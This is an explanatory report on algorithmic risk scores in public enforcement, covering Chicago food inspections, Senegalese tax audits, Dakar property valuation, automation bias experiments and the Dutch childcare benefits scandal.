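The city sorted inspectors into the six groups by how often they recorded critical violations, and named the groups after colours. The strictest group, purple, has a weight of 1.555 in the model, which multiplies the odds of a critical violation by about 4.7. The most lenient, brown, has a weight of −1.306, which multiplies them by about 0.27. If a restaurant had a 14 percent chance of a critical violation based on the other factors, its score would be about 44 percent with an inspector from the purple group and 4 percent with one from the brown group.

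No fact about the restaurant affects the score nearly as much as the inspector group does. A critical violation at the last inspection multiplies the odds by 1.5 in the weights that Kannan and colleagues list. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, by Singh and colleagues, gives the weights for critical and serious violations the other way round, which would make the multiplier for a critical violation 1.35. The two papers also differ on whether the input is the group that made the last inspection or the one making the next, but the owner has no control over either.

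In the city's original test on two months of inspections, the model put all 99 establishments linked to the purple group of inspectors among the first 234 of the 1,637 visits. Inspectors had found critical violations at 43 percent of the 99, compared with 14 percent of the others. The higher rate could reflect good targeting, or strict inspectors visiting ordinary restaurants. Kannan and colleagues recommended dropping the inspector group as an input because it raised the scores of restaurants that had passed their last inspection.

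Singh and colleagues could separate inspectors' strictness from real differences between kitchens because inspectors from different groups had visited most of the establishments over four years. They compared pairs of inspections of the same restaurant, one by an inspector from the brown group and one by an inspector from the purple group. Whichever inspector went first, it was much more common for only the purple inspector to record a critical violation than for only the brown one to do so. Restaurants that clean up after a bad inspection could explain this when the purple inspector went first, but not when the brown inspector did, so most of the difference must come from the inspectors.

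An inspector who rarely records violations may still be finding hazards. Singh and colleagues note that some inspectors may explain a fault and help the owner correct it during the visit without recording a violation. A kitchen inspected this way may be just as risky before the next visit as one with a violation on file, but its risk score will be lower.

### How strictness moves visits between districts

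Chicago inspectors work in limited parts of the city, so their strictness affects which districts come first. About 98 percent of the purple group's inspections were in Central, North and Far North, three of the city's nine large districts, or "sides". The brown group worked mostly in the west and southwest.

Singh and colleagues simulated the model's schedule over 16 periods of 60 days. In the order they had actually followed, inspectors found critical violations about equally soon in every side of the city. In the model's order, they would have found them sooner than average in four sides and later than average in five, including two with delays of at least 10 days. Much of the benefit to the favoured sides came from scheduling all their inspections earlier, including those of clean restaurants. Differences by the race and income of nearby residents were small, though Singh and colleagues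 are unsure whether their method could have detected larger ones.

The model may have saved less than the week it appeared to save in the original test, because part of that gain came from visiting strict inspectors' restaurants first. Such a schedule would also be hard to carry out, since those inspectors would have to do nearly all their visits at the start and then wait, or hand some to colleagues who might not record the same violations.

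Removing the inspector groups from the model does not fully solve the problem. When Singh and colleagues retrained it without them, the purple group's restaurants still tended to come first and the brown group's last. The remaining inputs must carry some of the same information. Past violations probably do, since strict inspectors record more of them. Three more elaborate retraining methods also left substantial differences between sides.

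Sorting each group's restaurants separately worked better. Suppose a strict inspector's three restaurants have scores of 50, 40 and 30 percent, and a lenient inspector's have scores of 6, 4 and 2 percent. A single ranking puts all three of the strict inspector's restaurants first. If each inspector instead starts with the highest score on their own list, strictness hardly matters, because it affects every restaurant on that list in much the same way. In the simulations, separate sorting nearly eliminated the differences between inspector groups and narrowed those between sides. It found violations later on average than the single ranking, but some of the single ranking's advantage may not have been real.

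The director who writes Chicago's inspection schedule may know which inspectors are strict. That knowledge would be a good reason to override a high score that depends mainly on who inspected the restaurant.

Changes in strictness can also distort the evidence on whether a model works. After Chicago adopted its model in 2015, the hit rates for several critical violations rose in routine inspections. If the model had been catching problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should have found fewer of them, but Kannan and colleagues found that hit rates rose in those inspections too. Health department staff told them that changes to the inspection programme, made after feedback from the state, could explain the increase.

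### The British rating tool

Concern about what a score measured helped end a British project before it went into regular use. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, an official record of the tool, describes a model that predicted the hygiene rating, from 0 to 5, that each new food business would get at its first inspection. The model was meant to help local councils with a backlog of these businesses after the pandemic.

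These businesses had no inspection results of their own, so the model relied on roughly 120 facts about their type, size, opening hours and surroundings. Some of these came from 2011 census data, which was more than a decade old by the time of the pilot. Two new kitchens of the same type could get different predictions just because they were in different neighbourhoods.

Another input was the average hygiene rating in each council's area, which could reflect how strict its officers were. This would probably have done less harm than in Chicago, because each council saw predictions only for its own businesses.

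*Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned*, an article based partly on freedom-of-information requests, reports that 15 councils took part in a six-week pilot in 2022, which cost £100,000. The model used census data on residents' country of birth, passport and language. It also appears to have used data on whether a business was Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian. The agency dropped the tool over "ethical concerns" that data on demographics and type of food could lead to bias against certain businesses. Many councils had also found their own ways to deal with the backlog.

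Neither account gives figures for the tool's accuracy, so it is unclear whether it would have found more unhygienic kitchens than council officers did. The Food Standards Agency had itself listed biased predictions among the risks, along with officers relying on the tool too much or too little. Officers usually consider the operator's history, how the business handles food, whether it caters to priority groups and how widely it distributes its products. The last two affect how much harm poor hygiene could do, which a predicted rating does not measure.

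## When do officials choose targets better than an algorithm?

Officials made better choices than a rule in field experiments on tax audits in Senegal, environmental cases in Peru and pollution inspections in India. In a fourth experiment, on property tax in Senegal's capital, Dakar, a formula did much better than the officials. Only the tax audit study compared targets chosen by officials with targets chosen by a risk score, so it is the closest to the restaurant pilot in Boston, where inspectors did worse than the algorithm.

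### How Senegal scored its taxpayers

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose which firms to audit without a formula, following rules of thumb such as avoiding small firms and those audited recently. Economists then worked with the tax administration to select about half of the annual audit programme using a risk score. In the experiment's public registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) write that inspectors' private information could be valuable, but that discretion makes discrimination possible.

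The programme has two kinds of audit. In a desk audit, one inspector checks a firm's tax returns from the office. In a full audit, a team may spend several weeks at the firm's premises and keep requesting information for up to a year.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, describe how they built the score:

1. They merged each firm's tax returns with third-party data, such as customs records, government payments to the firm and reports from its trading partners.
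2. They looked for discrepancies between the two. For example, a firm might declare sales of 60 million CFA francs in a year when customs recorded imports of 90 million.
3. They looked for anomalies, where a firm's figures were unusual for its type. An abnormally low profit margin is one example.
4. They defined a firm's type by its sector and size, so that they compared like with like.
5. They gave each discrepancy or anomaly a value, with higher values for larger discrepancies.
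6. They gave each indicator a weight.
7. They added up the weighted values for each of the past four years, then combined the years, counting recent ones slightly more.

The final version had four discrepancy indicators and six anomaly indicators, so the score was:

risk score = sum over four years of vₜ × (w₁s₁ₜ + w₂s₂ₜ + … + w₁₀s₁₀ₜ)

Each s is the value of one indicator in year t, each w is that indicator's weight, and v is the weight of the year. Discrepancies had larger weights than anomalies, because an anomaly such as an unusual profit margin may only reflect bad luck or poor management.

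In Chicago, a fitting procedure set the weights to match past inspection results. The researchers in Senegal chose the weights by judgment because they wanted a formula that inspectors could easily understand and because the tax administration had few digital records of past audits.

The inspectors and their offices proposed cases first. The researchers then took roughly the same number of firms from the top of the ranking in each tax office, skipping any the inspectors had already proposed. They also added some randomly chosen desk audits. A committee removed a few state-owned companies and some recently audited firms.

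Inspectors and the algorithm chose very different firms. Slides from EDI (2018), the research programme that helped fund the study, cover 779 desk audits, of which only 33 were chosen by both. The average risk score was 95 for the algorithm's choices, 33 for the inspectors' and 25 for the random ones, so the inspectors' choices looked almost random by that measure. But the tax administration tended to choose larger firms. In the 2019 programme, its choices had an average turnover of 463 million CFA francs, compared with 290 million for the algorithm's choices and 162 million for all firms.

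### Why the results changed between versions

The published estimates have changed a great deal as the study has progressed:

| Version | Chance that an algorithm-selected audit went ahead | Evasion detected, compared with inspectors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 4 points lower | Similar as a share of turnover |
| 2024 | Lower | Similar amount |
| September 2025 | 18 points lower | 89 percent less |
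| Early 2026 | 17 points lower | 47 percent less |

The 2024 entry comes from a seminar abstract by Brockmeyer. The September 2025 figures come from *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), and the revised figures come from *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026).

Better data may explain why the first two versions found similar evasion and the later ones did not. The 2022 results were preliminary and relied on incomplete records of audit outcomes, which the researchers planned to replace with records digitized by hand.

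The early and late results also conflict less than they seem, because they measure different things. If two firms each hide 10 percent of their turnover, an audit of the larger one recovers more money. In 2022, Bachas and colleagues already concluded that inspectors recovered larger sums by choosing larger firms with similar evasion rates. However, most of their detailed comparisons of the sums showed no clear difference.

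The change from 89 to 47 percent is harder to explain. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who checked the revised paper for the World Bank, reran its code on the original data and reproduced every main result. This makes a simple calculation error in the 47 percent figure unlikely, but they do not discuss the 89 percent figure. Estimates of detected evasion can depend heavily on a few very large audits and on how analysts treat the many that find nothing. Inspectors do better in both versions, but such a large revision is a reason to be cautious about the size of their advantage.

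### Bad targeting or neglected cases?

The algorithm's audits may have detected less evasion because the score picked the wrong firms, or because inspectors put less work into cases they had not chosen. Their spreadsheets labelled these cases "New methods". The head of the tax administration told inspectors to work through all their cases in a random order, but the researchers could not enforce this. Inspectors' pay and career prospects stayed the same, so they had no new reason to pursue the added cases.

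An inspector who leaves a high-scoring case unopened in effect overrides the score without recording a reason. In the 2022 draft's counts, inspectors started 57 percent of the full audits that they or their offices had chosen. As a rough calculation, suppose they started 40 percent of the audits the algorithm chose, which is 17 points fewer. Even if every audit that went ahead found the same amount, the algorithm's half of the programme would detect about 30 percent less evasion than the inspectors' half.

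If the 47 percent figure counts audits that never took place as finding nothing, those audits could explain more than half of the shortfall, and the algorithm's completed audits would have found about a quarter less each. If the figure covers only completed audits, the missing ones explain none of the shortfall.

The random desk audits may help explain why inspectors left cases unopened. They carried the same "New methods" label as the algorithm's audits, so inspectors could not use it to tell the two apart. In 2018 and 2019, inspectors started 249 of the algorithm's 786 desk audits (32 percent) and 119 of the 364 random ones (33 percent). They started about half of the desk audits they had chosen themselves, but that count of started audits is less reliable because in two groups of offices it exceeds the number selected for 2018.

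If the score was useful and inspectors had looked at each new case and pursued the promising ones, they should have started more of the algorithm's cases than of the random ones. They started both at equal rates, which suggests that they either reacted to the label or saw nothing more promising in the high-scoring firms. The label seems the more likely explanation, because inspectors generally preferred larger firms and the algorithm's firms were larger than the random ones. Brockmeyer also reports that observable differences between firms cannot explain why fewer of the algorithm's audits went ahead.

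The evidence that the algorithm targeted badly is better where its score was based on little data. Third-party data covered only about 28 percent of taxpayers. In the 2022 results for full audits, when a firm had no such data, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to start an algorithm-selected case than one of their own. Once started, the algorithm's cases were also 11 points less likely to uncover evasion. For firms with third-party data, inspectors started both kinds of case about equally often, and the algorithm's cases were about 10 points more likely to uncover evasion.

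Inspectors also spent less time on the algorithm's cases, averaging 19 days on each in the 2019 programme, compared with 41 days on each of their own. In 2024 Brockmeyer presented the faster audits as an advantage, but the later versions found the algorithm's audits less cost-effective. Smaller firms may take less time to audit, or inspectors may have given up sooner on cases they had not chosen.

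A lack of convenient information does not seem to be the main problem. For a random selection of desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors a readable file of the firm's data or a list of its three main risk indicators. Inspectors were 3.5 percentage points more likely to start these audits but found no more evasion in them.

Inspectors also kept a great deal of discretion outside the experiment. About 73 percent of the desk audits they started from 2018 to 2020 were not on the annual programme, so the method for choosing the programme can have only a limited effect.

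### Would a better algorithm have beaten the inspectors?

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues also simulated a machine-learning alternative to their formula and report that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The alternative was a random forest, the same type of model as Boston's Yelp model (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues 2025, *README*). At the design stage, a random forest had also predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simpler indicators.

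These results suggest that missing data limited the algorithm more than its simple formula did. Much of the evidence of evasion may never reach a database, and a more elaborate model can't recover it.

The simulation also has the selective labels problem. Inspectors almost never chose firms with turnover below 16 million CFA francs, so a model trained on their audits would have little basis for estimating evasion in those firms. The simulation is more informative about how to choose among the kinds of firms that inspectors already audit.

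### Assigning cases in Peru

A trial in Peru tested what managers know about their staff. At the country's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, legal analysts prepare sanctions against firms after an inspection finds a suspected violation. Managers normally decide which analyst gets which case. The trial is relevant to inspection because managers also decide where to send each inspector, though it did not concern which firms to inspect.

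*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts in the second half of 2023. The agency randomly assigned 56 analysts to receive cases from an algorithm and 39 to receive them from managers. The algorithm estimated how many days each case would take, then filled each analyst's available time to complete as many cases as possible. It also spread the work evenly and took account of legal deadlines.

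Analysts completed 38 percent of the cases the algorithm chose by the end of the year, compared with 44 percent of the cases managers chose. Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate a gap of 5 percentage points after adjusting for differences among cases and among analysts. The evidence for this gap is fairly weak. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, and without most of the adjustments the estimate is 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5.

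Managers seem to have done better by matching difficult cases to experienced analysts. When managers assigned cases, those given to experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those given to other analysts, compared with 3 points under the algorithm. The algorithm reduced timely completion by about 9 points for complex cases and about 1 point for the others. Fines and appeals did not clearly differ between the two groups, so managers do not appear to have gained speed by lowering quality.

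A better algorithm could probably have matched cases to analysts too. When the agency ran the algorithm in June 2023, it had not yet hired 34 of the analysts, so it prepared lists without knowing who would receive them, but managers knew who the analysts were when they assigned cases. The agency already recorded most analysts' experience, and the algorithm could have used it. Managers also know who writes well and who is reliable under pressure, which is harder to record.

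The trial may also overstate the value of managers' judgment. Because the algorithm handled more than half of the analysts, managers could give each of the others more attention than usual.

### Choosing polluters in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared a regulator's judgment with random choice. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and the plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often.

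The regulator normally concentrates its visits on a few plants. According to Duflo and colleagues, half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Random visits mostly went to plants that were not extreme polluters, but Duflo and colleagues had found in a 2014 version of their paper that the costs of regulation fall mainly on extreme polluters. On average, an extra inspection cost a plant only about half as much as an ordinary one, so it gave most owners less reason to clean up.

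To estimate how much discretion helped, the researchers built a mathematical model of how the regulator chooses plants and how plants respond. In its simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This measure is more useful than a hit rate because it counts the pollution that inspections prevent. But it depends on the model's assumptions, since the experiment did not directly compare equal numbers of the two kinds of inspection.

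The regulator did three times better than random choice, which shows real skill. Chicago's usual inspection schedule did little better than a random one. But random choice is a much easier standard to beat than a risk score. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator still had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A formula using the regulator's own past readings might have matched its choices, but the experiment did not test one.

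### Valuing property in Dakar

The temporary officials in the Dakar experiment had to estimate each property's annual rental value, which Senegal taxes at a normal rate of 8.6 percent. Most rental agreements are informal and the government has no reliable list of prices, so the officials visited each property, asked occupants about the rent if they could, and otherwise used their own judgment.

Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared this practice with two formulas. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with 41,609 properties, into two equal groups. In one, officials decided the values. In the other, officials entered 18 visible features of each property on a tablet, such as the state of the walls and doors, and a formula combined these with its location and size. The researchers also calculated values for the second group with a simpler formula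 that used no information from the officials:

ln(rental value) = a + b × ln(built area) + c × floors + neighbourhood effect

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and built area is the building's ground area, measured from satellite images, times its number of floors. To set the weights, the researchers hired licensed assessors to value 4,916 properties across the region. The assessors cost ten times as much per day as the field officials, so the government could not afford to send them everywhere.

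The researchers tested each method on 2,289 properties that assessors had valued. The average gap between the tax roll value and the assessor's value was 45 percent smaller with the first formula than with officials' judgment, and 56 percent smaller with the simpler formula. Because assessors had valued a representative sample, the comparison avoids the selective labels problem.

Officials undervalued expensive properties the most. Under the tax code, owners of the most expensive fifth of properties should have faced a tax of 8.6 percent of true rental value. They faced a rate of only 1.7 percent because officials recorded about 20 percent of that value. Owners of the cheapest fifth faced a rate of 3.8 percent, so the tax took a larger share of rental value from cheap properties than from expensive ones. The formulas raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2 and 6.6 percent.

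The formulas also treated similar properties more consistently. Differences between officials explained 34 percent of the variation in the valuation gaps, even though officials visited properties more or less at random.

Officials seem to have undervalued expensive properties mostly because they did not know what the properties were worth, rather than in return for bribes. Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of properties and asked them to estimate the values, with nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The officials undervalued expensive properties just as they had in the field. In the field, they also undervalued them to a similar degree whether or not they had met the owner.

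Some officials also let sympathy affect their estimates. They valued the same photographed property 31 percent lower when they read that its owner was retired, which people in Dakar associate with hardship. But retired owners in the study did not have cheaper properties or lower incomes.

The first formula should have been more accurate because it used more information. In tests with features the assessors had recorded, its average error was 31 percent, compared with 35 percent for the simpler formula. It lost this advantage in practice because the officials entered some features incorrectly. An article on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the type of wall cladding as an example.

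Officials' judgment still had some value for the cheapest properties. The formulas were more likely to overvalue these, which could overtax poor owners. Officials did better when they met the owner or when the property was rented, probably because they could learn the actual rent. If the government wants to avoid overvaluing cheap homes while keeping the tax roll accurate, Knebelmann and colleagues recommend leaving the cheapest fifth to officials and using the simpler formula for the rest.

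The formulas may have had an advantage because the same group of assessors supplied the values used to build them and the values used to test them. If assessors consistently misjudged some properties, a formula would reproduce their mistakes and still look accurate. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore built other versions from values reported in their surveys of owners. These versions were less accurate but still did better than the officials.

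### What separates the cases

The four studies differ in many ways at once, so they cannot show how much each difference contributed:

| Study | Who used discretion | Alternative | Basis of the alternative | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal tax audits | Career tax inspectors | Risk score | Researchers' judgment and patchy third-party data | Inspectors |
| Peru case assignment | Managers | Scheduling algorithm | Expected days per case, without analysts' experience | Managers, by a small and uncertain margin |
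| Gujarat pollution | Environmental regulator | Random choice | None | Regulator |
| Dakar property tax | Temporary field officials | Valuation formulas | 4,916 professional valuations | Formulas |

Data quality is probably the most important difference between the two Senegalese studies. In Dakar, the researchers could fit the formula to thousands of good estimates of the number they wanted to predict. The audit score's designers had no such measure of evasion, so they had to guess which warning signs mattered. Their score still did well in full audits of firms with third-party data. Boston's models are closer to the Dakar formulas in this respect because they drew on years of recorded violations at the same kinds of restaurants.

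Officials' knowledge also varied widely. The audit inspectors, whom Knebelmann and colleagues describe as highly skilled, specialize by industry or area and see how their own audits turn out. The officials in Dakar had four days of training and could rarely find out whether a valuation was right. But experience does not guarantee good choices, as Boston's inspectors saw the results of every visit and still listed cleaner restaurants than the models did.

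Task complexity matters mainly because it affects how much a formula can capture. In Dakar, a property's size and neighbourhood alone explained 86 percent of the variation in assessors' valuations. Firm audits are harder to reduce to a formula, because firms that evade tax try to hide the relevant facts and a successful audit also requires evidence that will survive the firm's objections. Peru's results fit this pattern, since the algorithm did almost as well as managers on simple cases but not on complex ones.

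Incentives matter most when officials have to carry out the rule's decisions. In Dakar, the tablet sent the features to the formula without showing officials the resulting value, so they could not easily work around the formula. In Senegal's audits, inspectors could spend months on a firm they had not chosen and gained nothing from pursuing. A score can look worse than it is if officials put less effort into the cases it selects.

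Neither Senegalese study found that a rule helped by reducing corruption, though corruption is a common argument for replacing discretion with rules. The audit score did not reduce corruption, possibly because the same inspectors still conducted the audits and negotiated with firms over how much they owed. In Dakar, ignorance explained the undervaluation better than bribery did. A selection rule might do more good where officials take bribes to leave firms off the list, because it controls that step.

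## When do officials lean too heavily on a score, and what does the law ask of them?

Boston's restaurant inspectors and Senegal's tax inspectors seem to have given an algorithm's choices too little weight, but officials can also give them too much. Automation bias means accepting a system's output without weighing available contrary information. Much of the research on it comes from aviation and medicine, where people work with automated equipment that is usually right.

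De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two kinds of error that result:

- Commission errors: an official acts on a wrong alert despite evidence against it. For example, a tax auditor treats a firm as an evader because of its high score, although its invoices explain the discrepancy.
- Omission errors: an official fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, an inspector walks past rats beside a restaurant's bins because the restaurant has a low score.

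An official can over-rely on a score without having automation bias. An inspector may understand the evidence against a score and still follow it because an override would mean extra paperwork or a risk of blame. Making overrides easier might help in that case, but teaching the inspector about automation bias would not.

### Why enforcement makes over-reliance tempting

Following a score is usually easier to defend than departing from it. If an inspector skips a restaurant with a high score and 40 customers fall ill there, the agency's files will show that the inspector ignored a warning. If the outbreak happens at a restaurant with a low score, the inspector can point to the score to justify skipping it. Some agencies add to the pressure to follow scores by making officials ask permission to disagree, as the Dutch food authority did with its INSPECT system.

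Fear of blame can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on which decisions inspectors must explain to their superiors. If they must explain only their overrides, they have a reason to avoid overriding the score. Having to explain every decision gives them a reason to look at the evidence.

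Heavy caseloads are another likely cause. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggest that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. An official with ten minutes for each file may check only that the score looks plausible.

Inspectors also rarely learn about the violations that a score misses, because of the selective labels problem. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants, of which 160 have a serious violation, and its inspectors visit the 200 with the highest scores. They find violations at 80 of these, a hit rate of 40 percent. The other 80 restaurants with violations are among the 800 that the inspectors don't visit. The inspectors' results would look the same if none of those 800 had a serious violation.

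Wrong alerts, by contrast, show up as wasted trips, so inspectors may become too suspicious of high scores and too trusting of low ones.

### Three experiments in the Netherlands

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to human experts. Participants imagined they sat on the board of a Dutch secondary school and had to decide which of three new teachers would lose their job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

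The scores and the written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed evaluation, and another teacher had the poor evaluation. Participants therefore had to choose which source to believe.

| Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed the score when it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
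| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants about equally, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. Most people in every group dismissed the teacher with the poor written evaluation.

The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent of those who saw the Moroccan surname followed the score against that teacher, compared with 8.6 percent of those who saw the Dutch surname. If the surname had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

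Nearly all of that gap came from the consultants' scores, which 12.9 percent of participants followed against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2 percent against the Dutch one. With an algorithm's scores, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that stereotypes affect how people use both kinds of advice, because the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. But the experiment gives little direct evidence of this for the algorithm's advice.

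The civil servants did the reverse, following the low score against 5.0 percent of the Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3 percent of the Dutch ones. They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had used nationality to select families for checks. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no clear difference between the algorithm and the consultants. The scandal may therefore explain much of the distrust, though civil servants may also have wanted to appear fair in a survey from a panel linked to the government.

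These experiments test automation bias only narrowly. The conflicting evaluation was in the same table as the score, so nobody had to look for it, and participants made a single decision without a queue of other cases. The experiments did not test omission errors. The task also had no correct answer, and if the score really was 95 percent accurate, the nine in ten people who rejected it may have relied on it too little.

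### Whether training helps

A more recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared a group from the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce this bias, but that doing so does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. An agency that warns inspectors against trusting a score too much should therefore not assume that they will use it well.

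People at a military academy differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison cannot show that training caused the difference. Inspectors also make many more decisions, and those decisions are less dramatic.

In Eiermann and colleagues' study, Douglas County caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own view. If the team and the score had both underestimated the danger to a child, the team would not have caught the mistake.

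### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

Researchers had a rare chance to see how officials respond to faulty scores in real work at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Their task resembles choosing premises to inspect, because the county cannot investigate every report. But hotline staff hear a fresh account of each case, while an inspector working from a list may have no new information about most of the premises on it.

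Starting in August 2016, staff saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If a child's score for removal was 18 or more, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory. Staff could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

Because of a technical fault, the system sometimes read a family's recorded history as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared staff decisions with both these and the displayed ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

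Staff paid some attention to the tool. They sent 58 percent of the cases with the highest correct scores for investigation before it arrived and 71 percent afterwards. The overall share of reports they sent for investigation stayed at about 45 percent, so they were choosing different cases rather than more of them.

Staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They referred 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory investigations, but only 57 percent of those marked by mistake because of the fault. Some of the referrals in that second group may have been justified, because the displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones. Many of these cases probably fell just short of the threshold and may have deserved an investigation anyway.

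Staff were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in the same range.

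Staff showed less sign of noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They may have been reluctant to drop any case in which a child might be in danger. A restaurant inspector who doubts a high score risks less by skipping the visit, so the balance between the two errors could differ in inspection.

De-Arteaga and colleagues name several conditions that probably helped. Staff could hear the caller's account and open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score may not develop the same skill. The tool also showed no reasons for its scores. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, or it might have persuaded staff that they did not need to open the original records.

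### What happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 percent for low-income families, and works out the final amount later. During the 2010s the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or their jobs. An algorithm was only one part of the scandal, which people often cite as an example of officials trusting an algorithm too much.

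#### The risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency ran a risk model each month before it paid rent and childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Developers built the model from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored each new application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

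The agency approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. The officials, not the model, decided whether these applicants were entitled to the benefit, but they did not learn why the applications had scored highly.

Selection alone could still do harm. The agency acknowledges in its own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), that new applicants got no payment until the check was finished. According to the study, people already receiving a benefit kept the old amount during the check, but Amnesty International reports that selection led to suspension.

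The model also selected people unequally. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). It found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for checks. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

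#### The officials and the rules

Officials also singled out foreign nationals without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty International adds that the tax authorities had to recover enough money to pay for their new fraud detection methods, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases.

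Under the rules, a small mistake such as a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share could cost a family the whole benefit. If a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments.

The courts upheld this strict approach for years. According to BTW Media, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, did not accept until 23 October 2019 that a parent who could prove part of the costs might keep part of the benefit. The court later admitted that it should have done so sooner. In 2024 a parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht*, concluded that wrong choices in making and carrying out the law laid the basis for much of the misery.

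#### Did officials trust the score too much?

Officials checked almost 93,000 applications that the model had selected, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. They reduced or stopped benefits in 60 to 70 percent of cases. To test whether the model's selection had made officials harsher, the agency compared 1,200 of these applications with 1,200 that it had selected in other ways.

Officials treated files that the model had selected in much the same way as the comparison group, which it had not selected. By law, they had to send a reminder before they stopped a benefit for lack of information. They often failed to do this in both groups, but more often in the comparison group. Among childcare files with an incomplete reply, they sent a reminder in 71 of the 221 selected cases and 14 of the 197 others.

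The one clear difference was in how often officials marked a person so that every later application would also get a manual check. They did this in 233 of 600 childcare files from the model and 186 of 600 others. The gap was largest where they had stopped the benefit, with 91 of 100 marked in the model's files and 51 of 100 in the others. Where they had left the benefit unchanged or raised it, they marked people less often in the model's files (10 of 200) than in the others (47 of 200). So a high score may have added to officials' suspicion once they had found a fault, but it did not make them suspicious of everyone.

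This comparison has serious limits. The agency's staff had also regarded the comparison files as high risk, so the study cannot show how either group fared relative to ordinary applicants. The agency found its comparison group for rent benefit unsuitable. It also did not judge whether any decision was right, and there are signs that many were wrong. In the childcare files from the model, 46 of 67 objections and requests for review succeeded. But people filed only 3,700 objections over the 93,000 applications, so most decisions went unchallenged.

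The scandal could have happened even if no official had automation bias. Suppose that 60 percent of all families have some fault in their paperwork and that the rules require officials to cancel the benefit for any fault. A model selects 2 of every 100 families with Dutch citizenship and 4 of every 100 without it for review. Officials read each file carefully and apply the rules exactly. They cancel the benefit for 1.2 of every 100 Dutch families and 2.4 of every 100 others. The hit rate is 60 percent in both groups, the same as if the model had picked families at random.

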